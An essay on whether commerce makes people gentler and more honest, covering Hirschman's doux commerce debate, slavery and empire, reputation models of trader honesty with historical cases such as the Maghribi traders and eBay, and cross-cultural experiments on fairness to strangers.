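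### What grows up around a sale

Émile Durkheim, a founder of sociology, had little faith in self-interest either. In *The Division of Labour in Society* (1893) he argued that it brings people together for only a few moments, and that "interest is what is least constant in the world". Two traders who are useful to each other today may be rivals tomorrow. Yet he thought that specialised work held modern societies together, because "our voluntary cooperation creates duties which we did not intend to assume".

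Suppose a baker agrees to sell bread to a school. After a year of daily deliveries, the cook plans meals around her bread, and the baker might feel unable to drop the school overnight for a hotel that offers more, even if her contract allows it. On Durkheim's account, obligations like hers hold people together, and the sales only give those obligations a chance to form. He never explained in detail how they form, and Hirschman notes that Durkheim later put his hopes in moral education and political action instead. That suggests he had come to doubt that such obligations would form on their own.

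Durkheim's German contemporary Georg Simmel thought that self-interest could produce more than passing contact, provided sellers had rivals. He pointed out that rival sellers are fighting over a customer, and that to win her they have to get close to her, learn her tastes and adjust to them. Competition, he wrote, often achieves "what usually only love can do", since a good businessman may guess what a customer wants before she knows it herself.

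This is a good answer to the charge that traders barely notice each other, but a seller can study a customer closely without wishing her well, as a swindler does. Knowing her weaknesses helps him exploit her as well as serve her, and his choice will depend a good deal on whether she can find out that she is being exploited and go elsewhere. Competition for customers also gives him no reason to take the same interest in the people who sew the shirts he sells.

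Durkheim and Simmel both assume that traders have some contact with each other. The most important point in Hirschman's article may be that markets can create important social ties only where they depart substantially from perfect competition, the model economists use to prove that markets are efficient. In that model, there are so many buyers and sellers that none can influence the price, and everyone has complete information. Nobody bargains, complains or adjusts to anyone else, and nobody needs to deal with the same person twice. Economists who praised markets mostly played down departures from this ideal, and Hirschman argues that they thereby gave up the chance to claim that markets hold society together.

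Reforms that bring a market closer to the textbook model, such as standard products and easier switching, also remove many of the encounters that were supposed to make people gentler, which is a problem for anyone who wants to defend markets on both grounds. A farmer who sells wheat at the exchange price and never learns who eats it has no equivalent of the baker's sense of duty to the school. If AI agents compare thousands of sellers and pick the cheapest every time, they will push commerce further in this direction.

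In a perfectly competitive market, everyone knows exactly what they are buying, so nobody can cheat and nobody needs to be honest. Cheating becomes a problem in anonymous markets where buyers have neither good information nor a relationship with the seller to protect them.

The trust that comes with close ties also makes it easier for firms to fix prices, and Smith condemned suppliers who got together as conspirators against the public. But by 1982 some economists had begun to explain why companies stay with the same supplier for years and complain about bad service before they leave. Hirschman thought this work might partly rehabilitate the doux commerce thesis.

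### Hirschman's map

Hirschman's larger aim in the article was to bring together theories whose supporters had ignored each other. He arranged four of them in a chart, two about societies where the market dominates and two about societies where older institutions and values still have a strong influence.

| | Good effects | Bad effects |
|---|---|---|
| **The market dominates** | Doux commerce: trade creates the morals that a good society and the market need | Self-destruction: the market wears away the morals it depends on |
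| **Older forms persist** | Feudal blessings: a pre-capitalist past leaves something valuable behind | Feudal shackles: old elites and habits stop the market from doing its work |

According to the feudal-shackles thesis, capitalism has been too weak. Schumpeter argued during the First World War that capitalism was peaceful by nature and that wars came from an aristocratic taste for heroics that it had not yet removed. By 1942, he was worried that capitalism was too corrosive. The feudal-blessings thesis comes from the political scientist Louis Hartz, who argued in 1955 that the United States had suffered from having no feudal past, because without an old order to fight, Americans had developed too narrow a range of political ideas. Burke isn't on the chart, but his argument would fit best alongside Hartz's.

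Hirschman then asked which of these theories could be true together. He doubted that self-destruction and feudal shackles could both hold in the same place, since capitalism would have to destroy everything useful it inherited and keep everything harmful. But he thought it "overwhelmingly likely" that doux commerce and self-destruction operate at the same time. Regular buying and selling builds trust and some feeling for other people, but it also spreads the habit of calculation into the rest of life. Just as a firm has both income and expenses, a market society's morals may be "constantly depleted and replenished".

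This is probably right, but as it stands almost any evidence would fit it. A rise in honesty could mean that commerce replenishes morals faster than it depletes them, and a fall could mean the reverse. Hirschman knew this and accepted some loss of predictive power in exchange for a truer picture. He said somebody would have to specify the conditions under which one effect is stronger than the other. Bowles's courts are one candidate, and Hirschman's point about perfect competition suggests another, whether traders expect to meet again.

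Historians have found Hirschman's account of the debate too tidy. Terjanian's conclusion to her book, *Commerce and Its Discontents (bis)*, criticises him for overlooking the eighteenth-century origins of the self-destruction thesis. Jean-Jacques Rousseau, to whom Hirschman gives half a sentence, was already arguing in 1755 that commercial civilisation made men slaves to money and strangers to virtue.

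Skornicki and Debray (2019), in *Après et avec Hirschman*, go further and treat doux commerce as a commonplace that only sometimes became a doctrine. A commonplace, in their sense, is a general claim that people rely on in argument because everyone seems to accept it already. This would explain why the eighteenth-century writers said so little about how commerce improves anyone. Skornicki (2019), in *La deuxième vie du doux commerce*, also doubts Hirschman's view that the idea disappeared after 1800. He argues that French writers transferred it from commerce to industry. Jean-Antoine Chaptal, a former minister of Napoleon, predicted in 1819 that industry would replace war with peace, although followers of the social theorist Saint-Simon soon saw competition itself as a new social war.

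If these historians are right, the doux commerce thesis was never a single theory, so no single piece of evidence could refute all of it. Each of its claims can still be true or false, and the history of slavery and empire is a severe test for some of them.

### Slavery and conquest

Karl Marx made the objection sarcastically in *Capital* (1867). After describing how the Dutch colonial administration had stolen people on Celebes to supply slaves for Java, he exclaimed "Das ist der doux commerce!" ("That is gentle commerce!"). Smith had considered the Dutch the most faithful to their word of any people in Europe.

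People were already making this objection in the eighteenth century. Terjanian's *Commerce and Its Discontents* opens with Firmin Douin de Caen, a minor French poet who wrote a hymn to commerce in the 1750s and broke off halfway through to condemn the slave trade as "odious". The *Histoire des deux Indes*, a history of European colonies and trade, first appeared in 1770 and went through at least 48 editions in 25 years. The philosopher Denis Diderot, one of its anonymous authors, called commerce the soul of the moral world. Yet Terjanian finds in the same work three kinds of commerce that civilised nobody: slavery, piracy and monopoly.

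One reply is that none of this was really commerce, because trade is voluntary, while slavers used force and the colonial companies had monopolies and armies. The political theorist Onur Ulas Ince is suspicious of this reply. In *Between Commerce and Empire*, Ince (2018) argues that Hume criticised ancient, feudal and Asiatic slavery but disavowed the link between commerce and the slavery of his own day, which was pivotal to the Atlantic economy. Smith did condemn colonial slavery and conquest, but Ince (2016) argues that he did not judge the settler colonies of North America as harshly.

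The reply is somewhat convincing for monopolies, which Smith opposed for good reasons. It is weak for slavery, because slave traders and planters borrowed, insured, bought and sold for profit, often in competition with each other. If violent trade doesn't count as commerce, then commerce is gentle by definition.

A better reply is that trade improves how people treat their trading partners, and slavers did not treat enslaved people as partners. Enslaved people could not take their business elsewhere or refuse to extend credit, so a slaver who worried only about his business had no reason to be gentle with them. The slave trade is therefore roughly what we would expect if the narrow claim about honesty between buyers and sellers is true.

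The broader claims are much harder to defend. Montesquieu's rule that manners are gentle wherever there is commerce is false if it covers everyone affected by commerce. His argument that contact with foreigners cures prejudice also looks weak, because European slavers dealt with African merchants and rulers for centuries and continued the slave trade. The hope that trade by itself leads to moral universalism is the hardest to defend, because European demand for sugar made it profitable to enslave more people. Commerce alone can't explain why Britain abolished its slave trade in 1807. Defenders can point out that Britain was a leading commercial power at the time, but it had also been one of the largest slave-trading nations for much of the previous century.

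Commerce also doesn't decide who counts as a trading partner. That depends on who can own property, go to court and refuse an offer, and laws and armies had settled those questions before any bargaining began. According to Hirschman, the violence of commercial expansion fell mainly on Africa, Asia and America while Europeans were praising commerce for its gentleness. He thinks the praise stopped when the Industrial Revolution caused havoc in Europe too.

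## When is fear for one's reputation enough to keep a trader honest?

The fear of losing business is the easiest of the eighteenth-century mechanisms to express mathematically. Suppose a trader makes the same kind of deal repeatedly and earns a profit of π on each. On any deal she could cheat, perhaps by shipping worse cloth than she promised, and gain an extra *g*. With probability *p* her customers find out, and then nobody buys from her again. She prefers money now to money later, so the next deal is worth δ times as much to her as this one, where δ is somewhat below one.

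As long as she stays in business, her later deals are worth δπ + δ²π + δ³π and so on, which adds up to δπ ÷ (1 − δ). If she deals honestly, she earns π today and keeps all of that. If she cheats, she earns π + *g* today but on average loses a share *p* of her future business. Honesty therefore pays when

*g* ≤ *p*δπ ÷ (1 − δ)

A trader who cheats and gets away with it faces the same choice at the next deal. So if she has no reason to cheat once, she has no reason to cheat repeatedly.

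### Smith's dealer and Smith's ambassador

Adam Smith's dealer makes twenty contracts a day, or 6,000 in a year of 300 working days. With interest at 5% a year, she hardly discounts the next contract, and her future business is worth about 123,000 times the profit on one contract. If her customers always catch a cheat, she gains by cheating only if a single trick earns her more than that. A government that signs one treaty every 40 years, about as often as Smith's ambassadors did, values the next treaty at only 0.14 times the present one (δ = 0.14). All its future treaties are worth about 0.17 times the present one, so it gains by cheating whenever that improves the treaty by a fifth.

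The table shows the value of future business as a multiple of the profit on one deal. This value is also the largest gain from cheating that an honest trader would turn down.

| How often the trader makes a deal | Customers always find out | Customers find out 1 time in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 times a year | 123,000 | 1,230 |
| Once a month | 245 | 2.5 |
| Once a year | 20 | 0.2 |
| Once in 40 years | 0.17 | 0.002 |

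Smith's dealer still looks very safe to deal with when she has a 99% chance of getting away with cheating. But the 123,000 contracts she stands to lose are worth only about 20 years' profit, the same as for the trader who makes one deal a year. Frequent dealing protects customers because each temptation is small compared with the whole business, so it doesn't help if the dealer can cheat everyone at once. Suppose she makes a profit of 4% on her sales and persuades her customers to pay for next year's orders in advance. If she disappears with the money, she takes 25 years' profit, which is more than the 20 years' profit she gives up.

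The dealer's row also assumes that all her customers hear about the cheating. If only the victim stops buying, and that customer bought once a year, she stands to lose the profit on 20 contracts rather than 123,000. With a 1 in 100 chance of discovery, she gains by cheating this customer whenever it raises her profit on the sale by more than a fifth. Smith's argument therefore depends at least as much on gossip among customers as on the number of contracts.

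If the cheat can come back under a new name that customers trust as readily as the old one, she loses nothing when they catch her, and even the smallest fraud is profitable. If she needs a month to win her customers back, she loses the profit on 500 contracts. With a 1 in 100 chance of discovery, her expected loss is the profit on five contracts, compared with the profit on 1,230 if she could never return.

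For reputation to keep a trader honest, then, several conditions have to hold together:

- Somebody has to detect the cheating. If *p* is zero, the right-hand side of the condition is zero too, however much business the trader has.
- The trader needs a lasting identity that she can't cheaply replace.
- News has to reach future customers, and it has to be reasonably accurate. If customers often condemn honest traders by mistake, honesty protects a trader less, and she has less reason to bother with it.
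- The trader has to be patient. At an interest rate of 50%, a trader who makes one deal a year values her whole future at two deals' profit instead of 20. A firm that desperately needs cash this week is in much the same position.
- Nobody can know in advance which deal will be the last. If a shop will certainly close on 31 December, its owner has no reason to be honest that day. Customers who realise this won't trust him then, so he has no reputation to protect on the 30th either, and the same reasoning runs back to the day he opened.

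### Why honesty needs a profit

The condition also implies that if competition drives the profit on each deal to zero, the trader has no future profit to lose, so any gain from cheating is enough to tempt her.

*The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) models a market in which no court enforces promises about quality and managers "place no value on honesty per se". Customers freely share what they know about firms, so a firm that cheats one customer loses all of them, and it can't start again in the same industry under a new name. Even with such well-informed customers, every firm cheats if the price only just covers the cost of a good product. Customers expect this and refuse to pay for more than the lowest quality they can check before buying, so they avoid being cheated but can't buy the good product.

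A price above cost can keep a trader honest, because he loses future profits if he cheats. Suppose a good pair of work boots costs $10 to make, and a bad pair that looks identical in the shop costs $6. If customers replace their boots every year, the maker needs a profit of at least 20 cents a pair, because at a 5% discount rate those future profits are worth the $4 he could save by cheating. If the boots last ten years, he needs about $2.52. Klein and Leffler call this premium "protection money" that customers pay the firm to keep its promise. Smith made a similar point in *The Wealth of Nations*, where he attributed goldsmiths' high wages to the precious metals that customers entrusted to them.

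The real premium has to be somewhat higher than in this example, because a firm that cheats will try to sell as many bad boots as it can before customers find out. Klein and Leffler calculate that at 5% interest, some premium will still be high enough to keep the firm honest, as long as it can't expand its output by more than 20 times when it cheats. Few boot factories could expand that much, but a seller of something that costs almost nothing to copy might.

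Competitors attracted by the high profits can't undercut the price, because customers would take a lower price as a sign of bad boots. Klein and Leffler expect them to spend money instead on things that become worthless if a firm loses its customers, such as a large sign with its name or an expensive carpet cut to fit the shop. The spending uses up the extra profit and works like a deposit that the firm forfeits by cheating.

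For the theory to work, customers have to judge whether a price is high because the firm is protecting its reputation or because it is badly run, which is difficult. Klein and Leffler recognise this and suggest that conspicuous spending on advertising helps customers tell the difference. But the basic point doesn't depend on such spending. A buyer who always picks the lowest price has no good reason to expect quality she can't check, because the seller earns no premium that it would lose by cheating her.

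Klein and Leffler also deal with the problem of the last day. Firms do close eventually, but if customers don't know when, the backward reasoning can't start. The risk of closure still makes future business less valuable. If a firm that makes one deal a year has a 5% chance of closing before each new deal, its future business is worth the profit from 9.5 deals instead of 20.

### The Maghribi traders

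The most famous historical example is the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants from North Africa and Sicily who did business all over the Muslim Mediterranean in the eleventh century. A merchant in Fustat (Old Cairo) might send pepper to an agent in Palermo, who could sell it, report a lower price than he received and keep the difference. Hundreds of the traders' letters survived in the Cairo Geniza, a synagogue storeroom for discarded writings.

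The economist Avner Greif used these letters in *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade* (1989) to argue that the traders had formed a "coalition". Its members hired only each other as agents, and none would hire an agent who had cheated another member. An agent in Palermo who cheated one merchant in Fustat risked losing work from all the others.

Greif's model in *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade* (1993) explains why a merchant would turn away a capable agent for cheating somebody else. An agent with a bad name expects little future work, so he has less to lose by cheating again, and an employer would have to pay him more to keep him honest. Merchants therefore avoid him out of self-interest, even if they feel no solidarity with the victim and don't believe the agent is a worse man than others.

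Several of the letters fit this account. A rumour spread that Abūn ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem, had embezzled a Maghribi elder's money. His associates were then ashamed to receive his letters, and he complained that nobody had been "repudiated as much as I have been". Khallūf ben Mūsā of Palermo sold a partner's pepper at a low price and later sold his own for more. He shared the gain, although he had no legal duty to and was planning to do less business with this partner.

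In *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital* (2008), the economic historians Edwards and Ogilvie rejected nearly all of this. They pointed out that the traders registered partnerships in court and sued each other over debts, and that the Muslim authorities sometimes sent soldiers to make a debtor pay. They also found Maghribis working with Muslim partners and agents, who would have had little reason to fear a boycott by Maghribis. They doubted that news travelled well enough for a boycott to work. Two brothers in Algeria wrote to a third brother in Jerusalem a year after he had died. Traders also didn't always believe what they heard. The same Khallūf told his partner that he would never have gone into business with him if he had listened to what people said.

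In his reply, *The Maghribi traders*, Greif (2012) said that he had never denied that the traders used courts. He said the question was whether a court could make an overseas agent hand over money, and he counted only four lawsuits about agents in all the scholarship that Edwards and Ogilvie cited. In one dispute, a merchant in Fustat went to court repeatedly without getting his money from Tunisia. He then threatened to publicise the agent's conduct "to the communities of Israel in east and west". Greif found at most ten Muslims among more than 550 known partners and agents. About 15% of the content of the letters concerned how other traders had behaved, so traders had plenty of news about one another, though it may have been slow to arrive.

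The two sides were closer by then than their tone suggests. In the published version of *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, Edwards and Ogilvie accept that some traders formed a web of trusted associates that helped enforce agreements. They deny that the web was exclusive or had a clear membership, and think it worked alongside the courts, much as in Christian Europe. Bernstein's later study of more than 200 letters, *Contract Governance in Small-World Networks* (2019), also suggests that a closed group wasn't necessary. She describes local clusters of traders joined by a few long-distance ties. In her account, such a network could carry enough news to discipline traders even when the news was unreliable, with little or no help from public courts.

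Greif's argument about overseas agents is stronger than his critics', though the small number of lawsuits in a chance collection of papers can't show how often traders relied on the threat of one. The letters are less convincing as evidence of a coalition with definite members and rules. Whether such a coalition existed matters less for the honesty condition than either side implies, because a trader had reason to be honest if gossip could lose him business with people he had never wronged, and the letters show that it could.

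Abūn's case also shows that this kind of discipline can punish a trader for an accusation alone. According to the historian Jessica Goldberg, whom Greif quotes, Abūn cleared his name but had little success in keeping or extending his network afterwards. Courts are slower than gossip, but they have to hear the defendant before they punish him.

### A judge without police

Gossip works less well when there are many traders from many places. Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, asked how merchants at the medieval Champagne fairs in France could have trusted people they might never see again. Their inspiration was the "law merchant", a body of commercial rules that merchants supposedly developed themselves, with judges from their own ranks. Almendares (2025), in *‘The Law Merchant,’ by Milgrom, North, & Weingast*, notes that some researchers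 doubt the law merchant ever existed as a legal code.

In their model, two honest traders each earn 1 from a deal. A trader who cheats an honest partner earns more than 1, and the partner makes a loss. If both cheat, they get nothing. No two traders meet twice, and nobody knows how a partner behaved before. Everyone therefore cheats at every opportunity, however patient they are, because no future partner will hear about it.

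Milgrom and colleagues then add a judge who keeps records but has no power to force anyone to do anything. The system works in these steps:

1. Before a deal, each trader pays the judge a fee to find out whether the other has any unpaid judgments. If either has one, or if either fails to ask, the honest trader refuses to deal.
2. The two trade, and each finds out whether the other was honest.
3. A victim can complain to the judge, at some cost, but only if he paid for the enquiry beforehand.
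4. If the complaint is valid, the judge orders the cheat to pay damages.
5. The cheat can refuse, but the judge then records the unpaid judgment for every future partner to see.

The cheat pays damages because he wants to go on trading. Paying them must cost him at least as much as he gained by cheating, but no more than his future trade is worth. The damages must also cover the victim's cost of complaining, or no victim would bother. In one of Milgrom and colleagues' examples, cheating an honest partner earns 7, which is 6 more than an honest deal. The fee for an enquiry takes a third of the profit from an honest deal, and the discount factor δ is 0.9. The cheat's future trade is then worth ⅔ × 0.9 ÷ 0.1, which is also 6, so only a judgment that costs him exactly 6 would both deter him and be worth paying.

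The cleverest rule is that traders can claim damages from a stranger only if they checked his record before dealing with him. Checking mostly benefits other people, because it helps deter the stranger from cheating anyone. Selfish traders would be tempted to skip it, but the rule gives them a personal reason to do it.

This account doesn't fit the history of the fairs well. *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?* (Edwards and Ogilvie, 2011) shows that the counts of Champagne ran four levels of public courts, which foreign merchants used. The counts also appointed fair-wardens, who by the 1260s could confiscate goods and imprison people. Town and church courts competed for the same cases. Because merchants could have debtors imprisoned, they didn't have to depend on a list of unpaid judgments.

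Yet the counts also used exclusion where their own officials had no power. In 1242–3, men from Piacenza kidnapped and robbed merchants in Italy who were on their way to the fairs, and the count threatened to ban every Piacenzan merchant unless the victims received compensation. Like the judge in the model, he was relying on the value of future trade, but he was prepared to punish a whole city for what a few of its citizens had done. The model is more useful as an account of how little information a reputation system needs, since a stranger only has to know whether a trader has left a judgment unpaid.

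### Ratings on eBay

Online marketplaces have something closer to the judge's list than the Champagne fairs had. On the auction site eBay, buyers and sellers could rate each other after a sale, and every later buyer could see a seller's score before bidding. Buyers usually paid first and hoped the goods would arrive.

Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The value of reputation on eBay*, ran the first randomised field experiment on an online reputation system. One of them, John Swanson, was an established dealer in vintage postcards with an excellent rating. He prepared matched pairs of lots, and a random draw decided which lot in each pair he would sell under his own name and which under a new identity. Buyers were willing to pay 8.1% more when he used his own name. Since the same man was selling similar postcards in both cases, most of the difference must have come from the rating.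 Fifteen earlier studies had given less clear results, partly because sellers with good ratings may also write better descriptions or have better goods.

An 8.1% difference is worth about $1.20 on a $15 item. Suppose a seller takes a buyer's $15, keeps goods that cost him $10 and has to start again under a new name. He then earns $1.20 less on each sale until buyers trust the new name as much as the old one. If that takes at least nine sales, he loses more than the $10 he gained. This seems a reasonable deterrent against sending nothing, which every buyer will notice, but it is much too weak to deter a slightly flattering description that one buyer in a hundred sees through.

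Resnick and colleagues also tested the effect of bad ratings on a new seller, and found that one or two made no difference to what buyers would pay. Bad ratings can do considerable damage to an established seller. Cabral and Hortacsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, followed eBay sellers over time and found that a seller's weekly sales went from growing by 5% to shrinking by 8% after the first negative rating. Later negative ratings had much less effect. This wasn't an experiment, and a seller who has become careless might also lose customers for other reasons. But the two results are consistent, since a newcomer has little reputation to lose and a seller with one bad rating has already lost a good part of his.

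Some of the other conditions were weaker on eBay. Sellers could register again with a score of zero. Resnick and colleagues explain that buyers therefore have to treat every newcomer with some suspicion, because otherwise a seller with a bad record could start again without losing anything. As a result, honest newcomers get lower prices. *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* (2004), an earlier version of Cabral and Hortacsu's work, suggested that some sellers also built up a good score cheaply by buying things before they started to sell.

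The last-deal problem also shows up in the ratings. Cabral and Hortacsu found that sellers received more negative ratings just before leaving eBay than they had on average until then. They may have cheated because they were about to leave, as the theory predicts, or some may have left because their ratings had collapsed. The pattern alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Who needs a conscience?

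Managers in Klein and Leffler's model don't need a conscience to keep their promises, but the people who watch them may need something like one. About half of eBay's buyers left ratings, although a purely selfish buyer gains nothing by leaving one. Resnick and colleagues attribute this to courtesy, much like saying thank you. If they are right, the ratings that kept selfish sellers honest depended on buyers who weren't entirely selfish. Milgrom and colleagues' model avoids this problem by paying victims to complain, but it requires someone to run the court.

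Fear for one's reputation also doesn't deter much of the cheating that customers can't detect. A mechanic can charge for a part that the car didn't need, and the customer will drive away satisfied and recommend him to her friends. More trade won't help, because a mechanic who has no chance of being caught risks none of his future business, however much of it there is. Only a better way of checking the work, or a mechanic who wouldn't cheat even if he could get away with it, would prevent this.

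Better checking doesn't help third parties, who aren't customers and so can't take their business elsewhere. A dye works that empties its waste into a river can have an excellent reputation among the shops that buy its cloth. They get the right colours on the right day, at a lower price than if the firm treated its waste. A family downstream doesn't buy the cloth, so its complaint affects the firm's profits only if the shops or their customers care enough about the river to pay more or buy elsewhere.

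## Are people in market societies fairer to strangers?

Most people who play anonymous games for cash share some of the money with a stranger, but how much they share varies widely between societies. Two large anthropological projects both found that people share more where they live by buying and selling. Someone who deals fairly only to protect his business has no reason to share with a stranger who will never learn his name, so trade may affect people's character as well as their conduct. Critics have mostly argued about what causes the pattern.

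### Why kinship and favours are not enough

Biologists explain much of the cooperation among animals by kinship and reciprocity. An animal that helps its relatives helps spread the genes they share, and one that helps a neighbour may get help in return. Neither explains why a traveller would deal honestly with a shopkeeper she could easily cheat and will never meet again.

One possible explanation is that people are fair to strangers by mistake. Human minds evolved in small bands, where almost everybody was a relative or somebody you would meet again, so people may treat strangers as if they were neighbours.

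In *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (2010), Henrich, Ensminger and colleagues propose a different answer. They argue that for most of human history, trading outside one's own group was dangerous. Some groups then developed norms of dealing fairly with strangers, which made such trade cheaper and more common. These groups prospered, and their norms spread as they conquered their neighbours or their neighbours copied them. Children who grew up with the norms learned to care about them for their own sake.

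An overlapping team had already explained the last step in more detail in *“Economic man” in cross-cultural perspective* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2005). They call human preferences "programmable", meaning that people pick up a sense of fairness from those around them, much as they pick up tastes in food. They cite experiments in which children copied a generous or selfish adult, still behaved that way months later, and judged other children by the same standard.

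Unlike the eighteenth-century theories, the cultural theory also covers people who don't trade. Adam Smith's dealer becomes reliable by making twenty contracts a day, but a schoolteacher in a trading town could learn the same norm without selling anything. The cultural theory also allows markets and morals to help each other grow, so it doesn't depend on whether Burke or Oman is right about which came first.

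If fairness to strangers is a mistake built into everyone's mind, it should appear in nearly every society. If it is a norm that spread with trade, people who rely mainly on markets should be fairer to an anonymous partner than people who grow or hunt their own food.

### The Machiguenga and fourteen other societies

The evidence began in 1996, when the anthropologist Joseph Henrich ran the ultimatum game with the Machiguenga, slash-and-burn farmers in the Peruvian Amazon. University students in many countries offer 40% to 45% of the money on average, and they reject about half of offers as low as 20%. The Machiguenga offered 26% on average, and their most common offer was 15%. They rejected only one offer, though more than three quarters of the offers were below 30%. When Henrich repeated the game with graduate students in Los Angeles, they offered 48%.

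To find out whether this was a fluke, twelve field researchers ran the games in fifteen small-scale societies across twelve countries, including foragers, herders and small farmers. All fifteen groups played the ultimatum game for at least a day's wages, six played a public goods game and three played the dictator game. Average ultimatum offers ranged from about 25% among the Quichua of Ecuador to about 57% in Lamalera, an Indonesian whaling community. The spread was similar in the public goods game, where the Machiguenga put 22% of their money into the common pot and the Aché of Paraguay put in 65%. No society's members consistently behaved as if they cared only about money.

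The researchers then ranked the societies by how much each relied on the market. They stood in a line, compared the group they had each studied with those of the people on either side, and swapped places until nobody needed to move. They used the same method to rank the societies by what they called the payoff to cooperation, which is how much people's livelihoods depend on working with others outside the immediate family. Lamalera ranked highest because whale hunters need a large crew, and the Machiguenga, whose families produce almost everything for themselves, ranked lowest.

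Henrich and colleagues admit that these rankings are subjective. The market ranking also ran so closely alongside two others, for settlement size and political complexity, that they averaged the three into one index. This index and the payoff to cooperation together explained 47% of the variation in average offers between societies. Their equation was

average offer = 26.1% + 2.1 × (payoff to cooperation) + 1.2 × (market index)

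The table applies it to six of the societies, using the scores in a manuscript version of the paper, *‘Economic Man’ in Cross-cultural Perspective*.

| Society | Payoff to cooperation | Market index | Offer the equation predicts | Actual average offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quichua (Ecuador) | 1 | 2 | 31% | 25% |
| Machiguenga (Peru) | 1 | 4.5 | 34% | 26% |
| Hadza (Tanzania) | 4 | 1.25 | 36% | 33% |
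| Orma (Kenya) | 2 | 9.25 | 41% | 44% |
| Aché (Paraguay) | 6 | 5 | 45% | 48% |
| Lamalera (Indonesia) | 7 | 9 | 52% | 57% |

Market involvement explains only part of this result. The predicted offer rises by about 10 points from the lowest market index to the highest, and by about 13 from the lowest payoff to cooperation to the highest. The Machiguenga were more involved in markets than the Hadza but offered less. The Aché had a market index only half a point above the Machiguenga's, yet made almost the same offers as students in Los Angeles. People seem to learn to divide things fairly from hunting whales or sharing meat at least as well as they do from trade.

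In several places, people behaved in the games much as they did in daily life. Aché hunters leave their catch outside the camp for others to find, and the meat goes to the other households. They made generous offers, and nobody rejected one. Hadza hunters also share meat, but they complain about it, and some wait until dark to sneak it home. They made low offers and rejected almost a quarter of them. Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, where a large gift puts the receiver in the giver's debt, people often offered more than half, and others often rejected these offers.

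### Counting calories

For the second project, published in 2010, Henrich and colleagues measured market integration instead of relying on anthropologists to rank the societies. They recorded the share of each household's calories that came from the market rather than its own fields, herds or hunting, and averaged the shares for each community. The Hadza bought none of their food, the Tsimane of Bolivia bought 7%, and workers in Accra and the residents of a small Missouri community bought all of it. Ten of the fifteen populations were new to the project. A total of 2,148 people played the dictator, ultimatum and third-party punishment games, with a day's local wage at stake.

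People in communities that bought more of their food made higher offers in all three games. The predicted offer in a community that buys all its food is higher than in one that buys none, by 17 percentage points in the dictator game, 10 in the ultimatum game and 11 in the third-party punishment game. If the sum to be divided were a day's wage of $100, the predicted gift in the dictator game would rise by $17. These estimates control for age, sex, education, income, wealth, household size and community size.

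Followers of Islam or Christianity also offered more than people who practised a local religion or none, by about 6 points in the dictator game and 10 in the ultimatum game, but there was no clear difference in the third game. The religious effect is less reliable than the market effect, because 89% of the sample belonged to a world religion and the religious effect disappeared once the researchers controlled for differences between continents. The market effect remained after they did so.

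Market integration accounted for 52% of the variation in average dictator offers between populations. But the full set of variables, including religion and income, accounted for only about 10% of the variation between individual players. People within every society differ widely, and averaging removes most of those differences. Whether a community buys its food is therefore a much better guide to its average offer than to what any one member will give.

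The association with markets was strongest in the dictator game, where nobody can punish the dictator. That makes these results better evidence about character than Bowles's student experiments, where the liberal market societies did better only when players could punish each other.

### Who pays to punish

Willingness to punish, by contrast, rose with community size. Henrich and colleagues measured it by the lowest offer a player would let pass. Someone who accepts anything scores zero, and someone who punishes every offer below an equal split scores 50. In their statistical model, the most common score rises from zero in a community of 50 people to 50 in a community of 5,000. This held both for people who rejected offers made to them and for observers who paid to punish on someone else's behalf.

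They think this is because gossip works badly in large groups. In a camp of 50, everybody soon hears who was stingy and can refuse to help him later, so nobody needs to go to any trouble to punish him. In a town of 5,000, most of the people he meets have heard nothing about him, so fairness depends on bystanders who will go to some trouble to punish a wrong done to somebody else. Without enough of them, a community may split. Ethnographers have found that settlements without effective ways to punish tend to do so when they reach about 300 people.

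Market integration made no difference to how much observers punished. In the ultimatum game, people in more market-integrated communities would accept slightly lower offers, though only when the analysis controlled for community size. They gave more than others did but didn't demand more for themselves. If trade teaches a norm of fairness, it doesn't seem to teach people to enforce it on others. This only partly supports Smith's hope that cheating becomes odious where most people are merchants, since people who find cheating odious might be expected to punish it.

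### Are the offers just fear?

People may make generous offers in the ultimatum game only because they fear rejection. Henrich and colleagues tested this by using the rejections in each society to work out which offer would have earned a selfish player the most. In most of the societies where they could do this, people offered more than that. The Hadza and the Sangu farmers, both in Tanzania, offered roughly that amount.

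Dislike of risk is an implausible explanation for the offers made by the Shona of Zimbabwe, who would have to be so cautious that they valued an even chance of nine dollars no more than four cents for certain. The researchers also found a more believable kind of caution, which came from not knowing how often others would reject an offer. In several societies, the average offer was just above the highest one that a very pessimistic player would expect to be rejected. The ultimatum game therefore can't show whether people made their offers out of fairness or caution.

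The 2010 results are much harder to explain by fear of the other player, because they include the dictator game. In the other two games, the market effect didn't shrink when Henrich and colleagues allowed for how readily each population punished. Adding an observer who could punish usually lowered what players gave, which is odd if fear was making them generous. The researchers leave that finding unexplained.

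Players may still have worried about the researcher. In a commentary on the 2005 paper, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and Thalia Gigerenzer pointed out that the games have a third participant, the researcher, who hands out the money and records what everyone does. The players were anonymous to each other but not to the researcher. The experimental economist Vernon Smith reported that when he and his colleagues kept even the experimenter from knowing who gave what, the share of American students who gave nothing in the dictator game rose from 20% to 64%.

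That is a large effect, but it could explain the pattern across societies only if people in market societies cared more than others about a researcher's opinion. The first project found no consistent link between offers and how long the researcher had lived in a place. In the second, some players made choices that were hidden from the experimenter too, and Henrich and colleagues concluded that differences in perceived anonymity were unlikely to explain the main results. The researcher's presence may well raise offers everywhere without causing the differences between places.

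In his commentary, the anthropologist Eric Alden Smith doubted that two of the 2005 paper's arguments could both be right. The paper argues that people bring habits from daily life into the game, and that reputation can't explain their generosity because the game is anonymous. But one of those habits is surely protecting their reputation, and they may keep doing it even when nobody can find out what they did.

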